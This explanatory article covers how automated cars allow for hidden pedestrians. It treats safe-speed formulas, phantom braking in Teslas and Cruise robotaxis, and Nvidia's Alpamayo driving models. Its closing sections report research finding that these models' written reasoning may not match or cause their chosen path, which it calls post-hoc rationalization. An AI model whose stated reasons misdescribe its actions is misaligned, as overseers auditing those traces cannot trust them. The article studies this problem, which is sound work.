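Software can allow for a person it has not detected. The basic method is to assume that a pedestrian is at the nearest point hidden from the sensors, and to drive slowly enough to stop before reaching it. This works well at a blind bend, where that point is usually some way ahead. Beside a line of stopped vehicles, however, the nearest hidden point may be level with the car's front bumper, which leaves no distance in which to stop.

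The planner therefore has to assume something about how fast the hidden person could move. Let *c* be the sideways distance between the queue and the car's path, and *u* the person's speed. After coming into view, the person takes *c*/*u* seconds to reach the car's path. In that time, a car travelling at speed *v* covers a distance of *vc*/*u*. If the person appears closer than that, the front of the car has gone past before they arrive. If they appear at that distance or further away, the car has to be able to stop. With a delay *t* and braking *a*, this means:

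*vt* + *v*² / 2*a* ≤ *vc*/*u*

Dividing by *v* and rearranging gives the highest safe speed:

*v* ≤ 2*a*(*c*/*u* − *t*)

With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, the limits are:

| Fastest hidden person the car allows for | 1 metre from the queue | 1.5 metres from the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, 1.5 m/s | 11 mph | 22 mph |
| Walking fast, 2 m/s | 6 mph | 14 mph |
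| Running, 3 m/s | 1 mph | 6 mph |
| Running fast, 4 m/s | No safe speed | 2 mph |

This simplified calculation ignores the chance that the person gets clear or that the sensors detect them in the gap, and it doesn't cover someone who runs into the side of the car. But it shows how much worst-case assumptions would slow traffic. A car that allowed for a child running out from a metre away would take nearly four minutes to pass 100 metres of parked vehicles, compared with 13 seconds at 17 mph. Since many city streets have parked cars along their whole length, a robotaxi that always made this assumption would be too slow to be useful and would frustrate the drivers behind it.

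Smaller precautions cost much less. Slowing from 17 to 15 mph adds less than two seconds over the same 100 metres. Moving half a metre further from the queue, where the road is wide enough, raises the limit for a running child from 1 to 6 mph. By the same formula, 17 mph at a distance of 1.5 metres is safe only if nobody hidden moves faster than about 1.8 metres per second, a brisk walk. (The width of the robotaxi's gap on 24th Street is not public.)

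Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is the best-known attempt to write such assumptions down. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology, and described it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas for safe distances and for how a car must respond when a distance becomes unsafe. One of the five common-sense rules behind it is to be careful where visibility is limited.

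Under RSS, a car must assume that any hidden spot could contain a road user moving at any possible speed, except where that would be unreasonable. Without the exception, normal driving would be impossible. A car waiting beside a building to join a main road could never pull out, because the building might hide a vehicle approaching at enormous speed. On a motorway, a driver would have to assume that the car in front was hiding a stationary one. At 30 metres per second, or 67 mph, stopping takes about 45 metres even with very hard braking, and people routinely follow more closely than this.

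RSS therefore lets the car make "reasonable assumptions", such as an upper limit on how fast a hidden vehicle is travelling. In one of the paper's examples, a child is hidden behind a parked car, and the self-driving car may assume that she will not suddenly move into its path. If she does, the car has to respond properly from the moment she becomes visible, but it has not broken the rules by failing to slow down beforehand.

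This assumption would excuse the robotaxi in the Santa Monica case. RSS belongs to Mobileye, and nothing suggests that Waymo's software uses it. The assumption also seems inconsistent with the rest of RSS, which gives pedestrians priority on a typical residential street and requires cars to be cautious around them. A child in plain view there therefore gets more protection than one hidden behind an SUV, though a driver has more reason to worry about the hidden child. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the rules, but nine-year-olds on their way to school can't be expected to follow them.

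This assumption can be changed, however. RSS allows its limits on hidden road users to vary with the place on the map, the priority rules and the layout of the scene, and its creators want regulators to help set such values. A regulator could require cars to allow for a walking child on ordinary streets and a running one outside schools at drop-off time, which means using a larger *u* in the formula above. The hard part is agreeing on the number, because it affects both how many children the cars might hit and how long everyone else waits.

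Schumann and colleagues ran into the same problem when they built the model behind ReD. It simulates many possible movements for each vehicle the driver can see and looks for actions that avoid a collision. When it treated every physically possible movement as a serious prospect, the modelled driver became far too cautious and took evasive action against vehicles simply driving in the next lane. The researchers therefore weighted the simulated movements towards those that follow road norms, such as staying in lane. If another vehicle starts to break a norm, the model stops assuming that the vehicle will follow it and considers the dangerous movements too.

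ReD models human drivers, but a robotaxi's planner could treat hidden pedestrians in a similar way. It would assume that nobody was about to run out until it had evidence to the contrary. In the published model, that evidence is another vehicle's behaviour. A hidden child's behaviour would become visible too late, so the planner would have to respond to the crossing guard, the time of day and the queue instead. It would also have to recognise when those cues no longer applied, or the car would still be driving slowly past the school at noon.

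## Braking where people see no danger

A car that slows down in case someone is hidden from view will often do so when nobody is there. Passengers see this as a false alarm. Owners of cars with driver-assistance features usually call it phantom braking, and Tesla owners complained about it so much that NHTSA investigated for more than four years.

### Phantom braking in Teslas

NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y on 16 February 2022. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2022) reports 354 complaints in nine months about cars from 2021 and 2022, an estimated 416,000 vehicles. By the end, the investigation covered 695,000 cars. The closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (NHTSA, 2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and about 25,900 incidents when Tesla's own records are included. None involved a crash or an injury.

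The complaints were similar. A car was travelling at highway speed with adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced features on when it slowed by 10 to 20 mph in one to three seconds. The driver could see nothing in the lane ahead. Many of the complaints described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lane and did not come to a complete stop.

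Those figures range from gentle braking (losing 10 mph over three seconds, or about 1.5 metres per second squared) to braking as hard as an emergency stop (losing 20 mph in one second). Even the harder braking leaves most following drivers enough room. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the gap between the cars shrinks by about 17 metres, which a car covers in 0.6 seconds at 65 mph. Only someone following closer than that would hit the Tesla. This may be why NHTSA found no collisions, though plenty of people do follow that closely.

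The suspected cause is Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. NHTSA wrote only that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data lined up with the switch. A plausible mechanism is that a dark shadow can look like an object to a camera but returns no radar echo, so removing the radar also removed a way to check whether the object was real.

Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Complaints are a poor measure of how often the cars braked. They also rose with publicity, such as news of the investigation, and some owners probably got used to the braking or gave up reporting it. Still, publicity alone seems unlikely to explain such a large fall. NHTSA closed the case without a recall, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said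 that closing it did not rule out a defect.

### Hard braking in Cruise's robotaxis

A similar investigation of Cruise ended in a recall. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reviewed 7,632 times Cruise's software braked hard. NHTSA concluded that the cars had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

The two totals are not comparable because Tesla's includes only incidents that people chose to report, whereas Cruise's includes every braking event above certain thresholds, whether or not the car had a good reason to brake. But the crashes suggest that sudden braking can be more dangerous on city streets, where people may be riding close behind.

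Cruise's explanation in the recall supports this. The company gave three causes of unexpected braking, and two involved road users following closely: the software could wrongly predict their path, or the sensors could become less precise at such close range. A car that brakes because it has misjudged the motorcyclist behind it endangers that motorcyclist. The third cause was a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead.

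A Tesla driver can press the accelerator when the car brakes for a shadow, but a robotaxi passenger can't. The passenger may never learn why the car braked unless it provides an explanation.

### How a shadow becomes an obstacle

A detector assigns each possible object a confidence score, and an engineer chooses the threshold above which the rest of the software treats the object as real. A low threshold catches a pedestrian in dark clothes, but it also means the software treats some shadows as real objects.

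Each kind of sensor has its own false alarms. A camera can mistake a life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus for a pedestrian. Basic automotive radar measures height badly, so an overpass can look like something standing in the road. A car can also detect a real object, such as a plastic bag, and wrongly treat it as solid.

Even very rare errors add up. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the software checks the road ahead ten times a second and wrongly reports an obstacle once in every million checks. It would then raise a false alarm about once every 28 hours of driving, or roughly once a month for someone who drives an hour a day.

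Engineers can require several detections in a row before the car brakes. This prevents braking for momentary glitches, but it helps less with a shadow, which is still there in the next image. Waiting for two more detections also adds 0.2 seconds, during which a car doing 25 mph travels 2.2 metres, a quarter of the distance available when the child in the earlier example runs out. Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was an extreme version of the same precaution.

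Forecasts can also cause false alarms. A pedestrian at the kerb might wait or step out, and the forecasting model gives each possibility a probability. If the planner brakes whenever there is at least a 5 per cent chance that a pedestrian will enter the lane, it will brake for many people who are waiting to cross. If it ignores any chance below 50 per cent, it will sometimes brake too late.

Missed dangers are much easier to measure than false alarms. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) tested an emergency-braking design in 400,000 simulated encounters, half with a braking vehicle ahead and half with something crossing the road. Among collisions that braking could have prevented, the design failed to brake in 75 of 140,292 cases with a braking vehicle and 8,387 of 34,663 crossing cases. The braking-vehicle simulations included only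 18 encounters that needed no braking, and the design braked in four of them. Eighteen cases are too few to estimate a false alarm rate, even though an ordinary drive consists almost entirely of moments when the car has no reason to brake.

### When slowing down pays

How sure should a car be before it slows down? Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *H* the harm that slowing down would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of slowing down for nothing. Slowing down pays when the expected harm avoided is greater than the expected cost:

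*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

When *H* is much larger than *C*, this is roughly *C* divided by *H*. So if a needless slowdown were half as bad, the car would need to be only about half as sure before braking.

In this example, a needless gentle slowdown has a harm score of 1. A needless emergency stop scores 100, because it frightens the passengers and the car behind might hit them. Hitting a rock scores 1,000, and hitting a child scores 10,000. These scores are invented, and many people would put the child's far higher. The example also assumes that either a gentle slowdown or an emergency stop would prevent the collision.

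| What the software has detected | Chance of real danger | Gentle slowdown pays above | Emergency stop pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ball, perhaps with a child behind it | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 101 |
| A plastic bag, recognised as one | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 11 |
| An object that could be a bag or a rock | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 11 |

The 1 in 6 chance for the ball, calculated earlier with Bayes' rule, is above both thresholds, so slowing gently and braking hard are both better than carrying on at the same speed. Slowing gently is the better of the two, because slowing from 25 to 21 mph already lets the car stop for a child who appears 9 metres ahead, and if there were no child, an emergency stop would be 100 times as bad as a gentle slowdown. If the child might appear closer than that, braking hard would avoid more harm than slowing gently, and with these numbers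 it would be the better choice if it avoided only about 5 per cent more.

The two rows about the bag show how the interpretability gap produces a false alarm. A passenger recognises the bag and thinks the car should drive on. The software detects only a generic obstacle, which could be a rock, so slowing down is the right decision given its information. This could happen even if the software gave collisions and needless braking the same weight as the passenger does. A better detector would fix the problem, but a higher threshold for braking would make the car hit more rocks.

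At a threshold of 1 in 1,001, even a car that followed the formula perfectly could slow down for up to a thousand false alarms for every real danger, and many passengers would never encounter a real one. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users described robotaxis as overly cautious and complained of frequent hard braking. Some of that caution may have been justified, but the hard braking is more concerning because a car that detects a cue early should seldom need it.

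The cost *C* also varies from place to place, and it can fall on other people. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), four vehicles got round it safely before an SUV trying to pass collided with a pickup truck. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain, and nothing hit the Waymo car. Stopping is often safe on a residential street, but software that treats it as safe everywhere has the wrong value for *C*.

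### Collisions from behind

If automated cars brake unexpectedly, human drivers might run into the back of them. In Waymo's figures to March 2026, which cover 220.6 million driverless miles, front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of the crashes with a reported injury, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

Per mile, though, Waymo's cars have fewer of these crashes than human drivers do. They were in 73 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48 per cent fewer than the 139 expected for human drivers over the same distance. These crashes make up a high share of Waymo's total because the gap with human drivers is even larger for other types, including collisions between vehicles at junctions, which were 96 per cent lower. The comparison group is everyone driving in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most and adjusts for the roughly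 one in three injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

These figures don't separate running into someone from being hit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, separated the two using data from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that Waymo's driverless cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years, and were hit from behind 40 per cent less often.

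The researchers read each crash report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, so that minor bumps did not count against Waymo. That left few crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 crashes of all types for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles. The 40 per cent figure is therefore uncertain, but it agrees in direction with the result from Waymo's larger dataset. Neither supports the idea that these cars are rear-ended more often than ordinary ones.

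Unexpected braking could still cause some of the collisions that do happen. Understanding AI went through 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that had caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo car from behind:

| What the Waymo car was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Waiting at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
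| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

At least 25 of the 48 cars were stopped where any car would have stopped. Understanding AI identified only a couple of possible cases of phantom braking. In one, the car stopped because it had detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In the other, the car began to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo did not explain why. A third car braked for a real dog in Phoenix, perhaps suddenly enough to surprise the driver behind.

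Understanding AI relied on crash descriptions written by Waymo, which is an important limitation. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read such descriptions from all the American operators and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other. The model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of these, though it was instructed to go by the contact and ignore fault. A human reader might do better, but an operator has little reason to mention that its car braked unnecessarily.

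Jang therefore used the recorded points of contact to compare how often automated vehicles hit others and how often they were hit. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, other drivers hit automated vehicles about eight times as often as the reverse. Jang also found no sign that abrupt braking was inflating the number of times others hit these vehicles, which were stationary in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven ones. That comparison is not a very good test, because a car hit while braking sharply is still moving, so the lower figure is compatible with abrupt braking too.

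Cruise's ten crashes remain the clearest evidence that hard braking by robotaxis can contribute to collisions. Nobody has shown that hard braking is a common cause of Waymo's collisions. To find out whether it is, investigators would need the car's speed and detections in the last few seconds before each collision, and a count of how often the same cars brake hard without being hit.

### Throwing the ball on purpose

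Cautious cars might also change how people behave around them. In *Self driving cars and the child-ball problem*, the British geographer John Adams (2015) took up KPMG's example of the ball and argued that it was easy to teach a car to expect the child but hard to decide what the car should do next. If it slammed on the brakes, children would make a game of throwing balls to stop cars. Adults would learn that they could walk into the road whenever they liked, and cyclists would ride two or three abreast while cars queued behind them. Adams, who rather liked the idea as a pedestrian and cyclist in London, called the result "deferential paralysis" in *Driverless cars and the sacred cow problem*.

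Adam Millard-Ball, then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, turned this into a game of chicken at a crosswalk. A pedestrian weighs the time saved by crossing now against the risk that the driver won't stop. In simplified form, crossing pays when:

time saved > chance the car doesn't stop × cost of being hit

With a human driver, that chance is never negligible, because the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. With a car that always yields, it is close to zero, so the pedestrian should always cross. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagined Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked in 2050. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three possible outcomes: pedestrians take over city centres, governments fence them off and fine them, or people keep driving themselves because a human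 driver can still make pedestrians give way.

San Francisco and Phoenix now have large robotaxi fleets. By March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 67 million driverless miles in the San Francisco Bay Area and 81 million in Phoenix, so pedestrians have not brought them to a standstill. Waymo also reports six crashes that injured a pedestrian, compared with 81 expected for human drivers. That doesn't show that people rarely step out in front of the cars, because a car that stops for everyone who does would also have few such crashes. Robotaxis are still a small part of the traffic, so a pedestrian who steps out without looking will usually meet a human driver, but anyone who recognises a robotaxi by its sensors could take advantage of that car.

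Some drivers already seem to take advantage of robotaxis' caution. Users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* said that other vehicles cut in front of robotaxis because the robotaxis drive so conservatively. In one of the 78 crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, a driver cut off a Waymo car, waited for it to stop and reversed into it twice, apparently on purpose. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often people step or drive in front of robotaxis because they expect the cars to yield, so the size of the problem is unknown.

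Research on pedestrians gives mixed results. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026), pedestrians gave way more often to automated cars than to human-driven ones, perhaps because they were unsure what an unfamiliar kind of car would do. A computer model generated these encounters, so they are weak evidence about real streets. If unfamiliarity is the reason, their caution should fade as people get used to the cars.

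In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) had 27 volunteers each cross the path of a real vehicle 20 times. Twice a second, the vehicle chose between full and half speed. It became more likely to slow down as it and the pedestrian got closer, but never certain to. Pedestrians went first in 57 per cent of the conflicts. That figure means little by itself, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. The vehicle was also limited to 0.2 metres per second, far below walking pace, and the volunteers had to take tiny steps to match it.

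A person on board could cut the power at any moment, and the three volunteers involved in the emergency stops all said afterwards that they had deliberately tested this safeguard and would have been less aggressive without it. Adams and Millard-Ball predicted this behaviour, though only three people showed it here, and they were in no danger. Soni and Fox suggest that cars could discourage it by keeping a very small risk of collision, or by coming uncomfortably close without touching anyone. A regulator seems very unlikely to approve the first, and a car that deliberately crowds pedestrians would frighten many who had done nothing wrong.

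The threshold calculation suggests that the car can respond to the ball game by slowing gently. Suppose so many children play it that balls with no child about to run out become ten times as common. The ball is then weaker evidence, and the chance that a child will run out falls from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 51. That is still far above 1 in 10,001, the chance at which a gentle slowdown becomes worthwhile, so the car should keep slowing down. But the game Adams described depends on the car slamming on its brakes, and this car would only slow from 25 to 21 mph when a child threw a ball at it.

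## Driving models that reason in words

Slowing gently for a ball only helps if the software infers that a child may follow it. Engineers can write that rule by hand, but they would need many others like it. Models trained on text and images may offer a shortcut. People have written so much about children and balls that such a model has probably learned the connection before anyone trains it to drive.

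A vision-language-action model is meant to bring this knowledge into a car. It takes in camera images and text and produces a driving path and a reasoning trace, the stated reason for that path. Nvidia used the example of the ball when it launched its Alpamayo models. It has published their design and weights (the numbers a network learns in training), so outside researchers can test them.

### How Alpamayo produces words and a path

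Nvidia's Alpamayo, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), joins a vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason to a smaller network, the action expert, which produces the car's path. Nvidia had already trained Cosmos-Reason on 3.7 million questions and answers meant to teach physical common sense. It then added 100,000 driving examples that mark important objects and explain the driver's next action.

The model works in this order:

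1. It converts the camera images and the car's recent movement into tokens, the small units that a language model processes.
2. Cosmos-Reason writes the reasoning trace, about 40 tokens long.
3. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a sequence of accelerations and curves.
4. A simple formula for how cars move turns that sequence into 64 positions, covering the next 6.4 seconds.

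The action expert has access to Cosmos-Reason's internal state for the images, the movement and the words together. The words can therefore influence the path, but the action expert could also rely on the images without using the words. The design doesn't force the path to follow the stated reason, so Nvidia has to encourage the two to match in training.

The whole process took 99 milliseconds on a powerful workstation graphics card, including 70 milliseconds to write the trace. A car doing 25 mph travels about 0.8 metres in those 70 milliseconds. The hazard models described earlier took well over a second to write out their reasoning, so a short trace saves most of that time.

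### Labelling decisions and their causes

To teach the model to write traces, Nvidia built a dataset called Chain of Causation, with 700,000 segments of driving video. People labelled or checked roughly a tenth of it, and models such as GPT-5 labelled the rest.

Nvidia found three common faults in older datasets' explanations. Some gave vague advice to be careful, some mentioned irrelevant background such as sunny weather, and some cited causes that appeared in the video only after the driver had acted. Nvidia designed its own procedure to prevent all three.

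Each label belongs to one moment, usually half a second before the driver starts to brake or steer. The annotator first watches only the two seconds leading up to that moment and notes anything that might affect the driver. The annotator then watches the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and chooses the decision from a fixed list. The list has seven options for speed, such as yielding or following the car ahead, and eight for position, such as changing lanes or moving over slightly within the lane. The annotator can choose at most one of each, and then writes a short explanation using only the causes noted at the start.

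A second annotator checks the result. Under one rule, annotators should prefer the immediate cause. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, the label should cite the car ahead and leave out the light.

This makes the labels clear and easy to check, but nobody asked the drivers why they acted. The annotator sees what a driver did and works out a plausible reason. If a driver slowed down because she remembered a child once running out in front of her, the video doesn't show that memory.

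### Training the words to match the path

Nvidia first trained the model to predict paths, then to imitate the explanations and the drivers in the Chain of Causation data. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each scene several times and was trained towards the attempts that earned higher rewards. Another AI model graded the reasoning from 0 to 5 against the labelled explanation. A simple program checked whether the reasoning and the path described the same manoeuvre. A further reward was higher for safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's.

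Nvidia tested these rewards on a small version of the model, with half a billion parameters:

| Training | Reasoning grade | Words match path | Average path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus rewards for reasoning and matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus all three rewards | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

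Rewarding only good reasoning made the explanations better but less likely to match what the car was about to do. An engineer who read only the explanations would have thought the model had improved a lot. Adding a reward for matching fixed the mismatch, at least by the measure Nvidia was training on.

### The baselines behind the 2025 results

Nvidia reported that its model planned up to 12 per cent more accurately on hard cases than the same model trained to output only paths. The model produced six paths for each scene, and the score was the average distance between the human driver's path and the closest of the six. This was 0.868 metres, against 0.994 metres for the path-only version. The measure is generous because a car can follow only one path.

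Another model in the comparison learned to name basic actions, such as "gentle decelerate", without giving causes. Its error was 0.928 metres, so naming the actions alone gave about half of the improvement. The causes may explain the other half, though the full traces also contain more detailed decisions.

In simulation, close encounters with other road users fell by 25 per cent, from 4 per cent of scenes to 3 per cent. With only 75 scenes, that is roughly a drop from three scenes to two. The margins of error were 3 and 2 percentage points, so the improvement could easily be chance. The car also left the road 35 per cent less often, with the rate falling from 17 to 11 per cent, which is better evidence of improvement. Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet about Alpamayo, mistakenly gives the 35 per cent figure for close encounters.

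The other vehicles and pedestrians in the simulation followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. Nvidia also drove the model through city streets without human intervention, but its account gives no distance or number of trips.

### What the 2026 releases changed

In January 2026 Nvidia renamed Alpamayo-R1 as Alpamayo 1, and it has since released two successors. Alpamayo 2 Super, whose weights came out in August, is more than three times the size of the earlier models. These are Nvidia's own results:

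| Model | Parameters | Path error on hard cases | Simulation score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | 10 billion | 1.22 m | 0.73 | Not given |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | 0.916 m | 1.37 ± 0.10 | 0.414 |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | 34 billion | 0.911 m | 1.50 ± 0.13 | 0.433 |

The simulation score is based on how far the car drives between incidents. Most of the improvement came with Alpamayo 1.5, which was no larger than its predecessor but added reinforcement learning. The much larger Alpamayo 2 Super reduced the path error by only half a centimetre, and its simulation score is within the margin of error of the previous model's.

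The reasoning score comes from a benchmark of unusual scenes, on which Nvidia lists OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5 at 0.502, well above either driving model. Specialised driving models apparently do not yet explain unfamiliar scenes better than a strong general model does.

Alpamayo 2 Super can now process views from all around the car. When it answers a question about the scene, it can also draw a box around each object it mentions, so a reviewer can check whether those objects exist. The model can label new recordings too, but by default it uses the path the car went on to take, so these labels explain an action the model was already given.

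With input from seven cameras, Alpamayo 2 Super needs more memory than Nvidia's in-car computer has, so, like its predecessors, it is used to train smaller models. Nvidia expects the first production cars with those smaller models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

### Can a label include a child nobody has seen?

Suppose one of the recordings shows a ball rolling out between parked cars and the driver slowing down. If the driver took a second to react, the ball would have been visible for half a second at the labeled moment, so the annotator could cite it as a cause. A model trained on enough labels like this could learn to slow down for balls.

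The child is harder to include. Nvidia's rules require evidence from the first two seconds, and the ball is evidence of a child, so they don't strictly forbid the inference. The annotator can also mark a cause as uncertain. But the rule about immediate causes favours the ball over the child, and a checker could easily mistake "a child may follow" for the vague advice that Nvidia wanted to remove. The fixed list of decisions doesn't clearly cover slowing down for a child who may not be there, because yielding is for specific road users and adapting speed is for features such as bends and speed bumps.

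Reinforcement learning could discourage the inference further. The grading model compares the reasoning with the label and receives only the last set of images. If the label mentions only the ball, reasoning that adds a child may appear to include an invented object and earn a lower grade.

The reason the car gives for slowing down for the ball matters, because a model that has learned only that balls are a reason to slow has no reason to stay slow once the ball has left the lane. It also has less basis for slowing when the cue is something else, such as an ice-cream van.

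Sustained caution is even less likely to get a label. Nvidia selects moments when a driver's behaviour changes, along with a few "proactive" situations in which the driver is preparing for something. These are bends, junctions, blocked lane changes, obstacles the driver can't yet pass, and visible pedestrians waiting to cross. A careful driver passing the queue outside the school in Santa Monica might have kept to 13 mph throughout the clip, anticipating the whole time. There would be no obvious moment to label because the speed never changed.

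CogDriver, a driving dataset and model, has a stricter rule for its annotator, an AI model with 72 billion parameters. The instructions published in *CogDriver* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tell the annotator to describe only what is clearly visible. If something is hidden, the annotator must "not mention or infer its existence". Taken literally, this prevents it from mentioning that a child might be behind a parked car.

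The same instructions ask for "potential risks" and strategies for staying safe, which are hard to give without mentioning anything unseen. One of the published labels breaks the stricter rule. For a foggy scene with a food stall beside the road, the annotator wrote that the stall might attract more pedestrians and called for extra caution. Good drivers make this kind of inference, but here it appears only in the description of the scene. The explanation of the car's action cites the fog and a pedestrian already crossing, but not the stall.

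Both teams had good reason to be strict, since these models often invent things, as the hazard models described earlier did. A label could guard against invention and still allow inference if it listed visible objects and inferred ones separately and required a visible cue for each inferred one. For example, it could include a child inferred from a visible ball, but not a child with no cue. Nvidia's labels already come close to this, because they have a place for uncertainty and require visible evidence.

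### How models compare with people and with the right answer

The interpretability gap depends on what people expect, so it is useful to ask people and models the same questions about the same street. Cespedes, Chincha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Robusto-2* with ten drivers from Lima, ten from New York and ten vision-language models. Each answered 20 questions about each of 20 five-second clips, for 12,000 answers in total. Some questions were factual, while others asked for a hazard rating from 1 to 10 or what would have had to happen for the driver to crash.

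Drivers from the two cities gave similar answers, but people and models differed. Another language model judged how well pairs of written answers agreed, from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. The average between people and models was 0.218. Two of the ten models belonged to the same family as the judge, and without them the average fell to almost exactly zero. The slight agreement between people and models may therefore have come mostly from the judge's bias towards models in its own family.

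*Robusto-2* measures agreement, not correctness, so it can't show who understood a street better. Cespedes and colleagues chose the clips on which the models disagreed most with one another, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary streets.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) scores answers as right or wrong. It has 7,285 questions about real scenes in Boston and Singapore, and classifies what is visible by its effect on the car. A green light at a junction is "active" because the car is moving in response to it. A pedestrian standing by the crosswalk is "dormant" because she has no effect now but would if she stepped out. A car parked on the shoulder is a "distractor" because it has no plausible effect.

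The questions about dormant objects, about a fifth of the total, come closest to hazard prediction. One type asks why something visible isn't affecting the car yet, and another asks what single change would make it matter. These are some of the results:

| Model | All questions | Dormant objects |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason 2 | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.0% | 64.1% |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3% | 63.9% |
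| Alpamayo 1.5 | 36.9% | 30.7% |
| Average of all 13 models | 52.5% | 48.5% |

Alpamayo 1.5 scored below the 45.8 per cent that guessing would score overall, which suggests that lack of knowledge wasn't its only problem. The benchmark counts an answer as wrong if its program can't find a clear yes, no or letter, and a model trained to write driving explanations may often have failed to give one.

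Even so, after training for driving, Alpamayo 1.5 scored about 34 percentage points below Cosmos-Reason 2, the model Nvidia built it on. OpenREAD, another driving model, scored only about 2 points below a general model built on the same base. Chembu and colleagues attribute the difference to rewards. They argue that grading answers for correctness preserved the ability to reason about causes, while tying the reasoning to recorded paths damaged it. That explanation is plausible, but it rests on only four pairs of models. If it is right, teaching a language model to drive can remove some of the common sense that makes such models attractive for driving.

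*CausalDriveBench* still wouldn't show whether a model predicts the child, because it counts an object as dormant only if the object is visible and could affect the car within half a second. The benchmark also treats the parked car as irrelevant, whereas driving instructors teach learners that it may hide someone. A model that flagged the car for that reason could lose marks.

The hazard clips described earlier are a closer test of the ball problem, because many of them involve someone out of sight. Even models trained on such clips did poorly at identifying the hazard. The two sets of scores can't be compared directly, but neither is evidence that learning from a lot of text is enough for a model to make these inferences reliably.

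### Does the stated reason affect the path?

Suppose a model writes that a child may follow the ball, and the car slows down. The words may have caused the car to slow, or the model may have chosen the path from the images and produced a convincing explanation alongside it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, calls the second possibility "post-hoc rationalization". Nvidia offers the reasoning traces as a way to audit a car's decisions, but if the reasoning didn't cause the driving, an engineer who corrected it might not change how the car drives.

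Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by editing the words. They let a model write its trace, changed the text, and had the model produce a path from the same images and the edited text. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one stating that the road was clear. Any change in wording can disturb a model slightly, so they also tried a harmless paraphrase and subtracted its effect:

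effect of the meaning = shift in path after changing the meaning − shift in path after rewording

In tests of Alpamayo 1.5 on 349 recorded driving events, rewriting the decision in its reasoning trace moved its path an average of 0.64 metres more than paraphrasing the trace did. Blanking out the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres, so rewriting the decision had about 19 per cent as much effect. Two other ways of changing the decision had 14 and 18 per cent as much. Deleting the trace altogether had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, so the model hardly needed the trace to choose a path.

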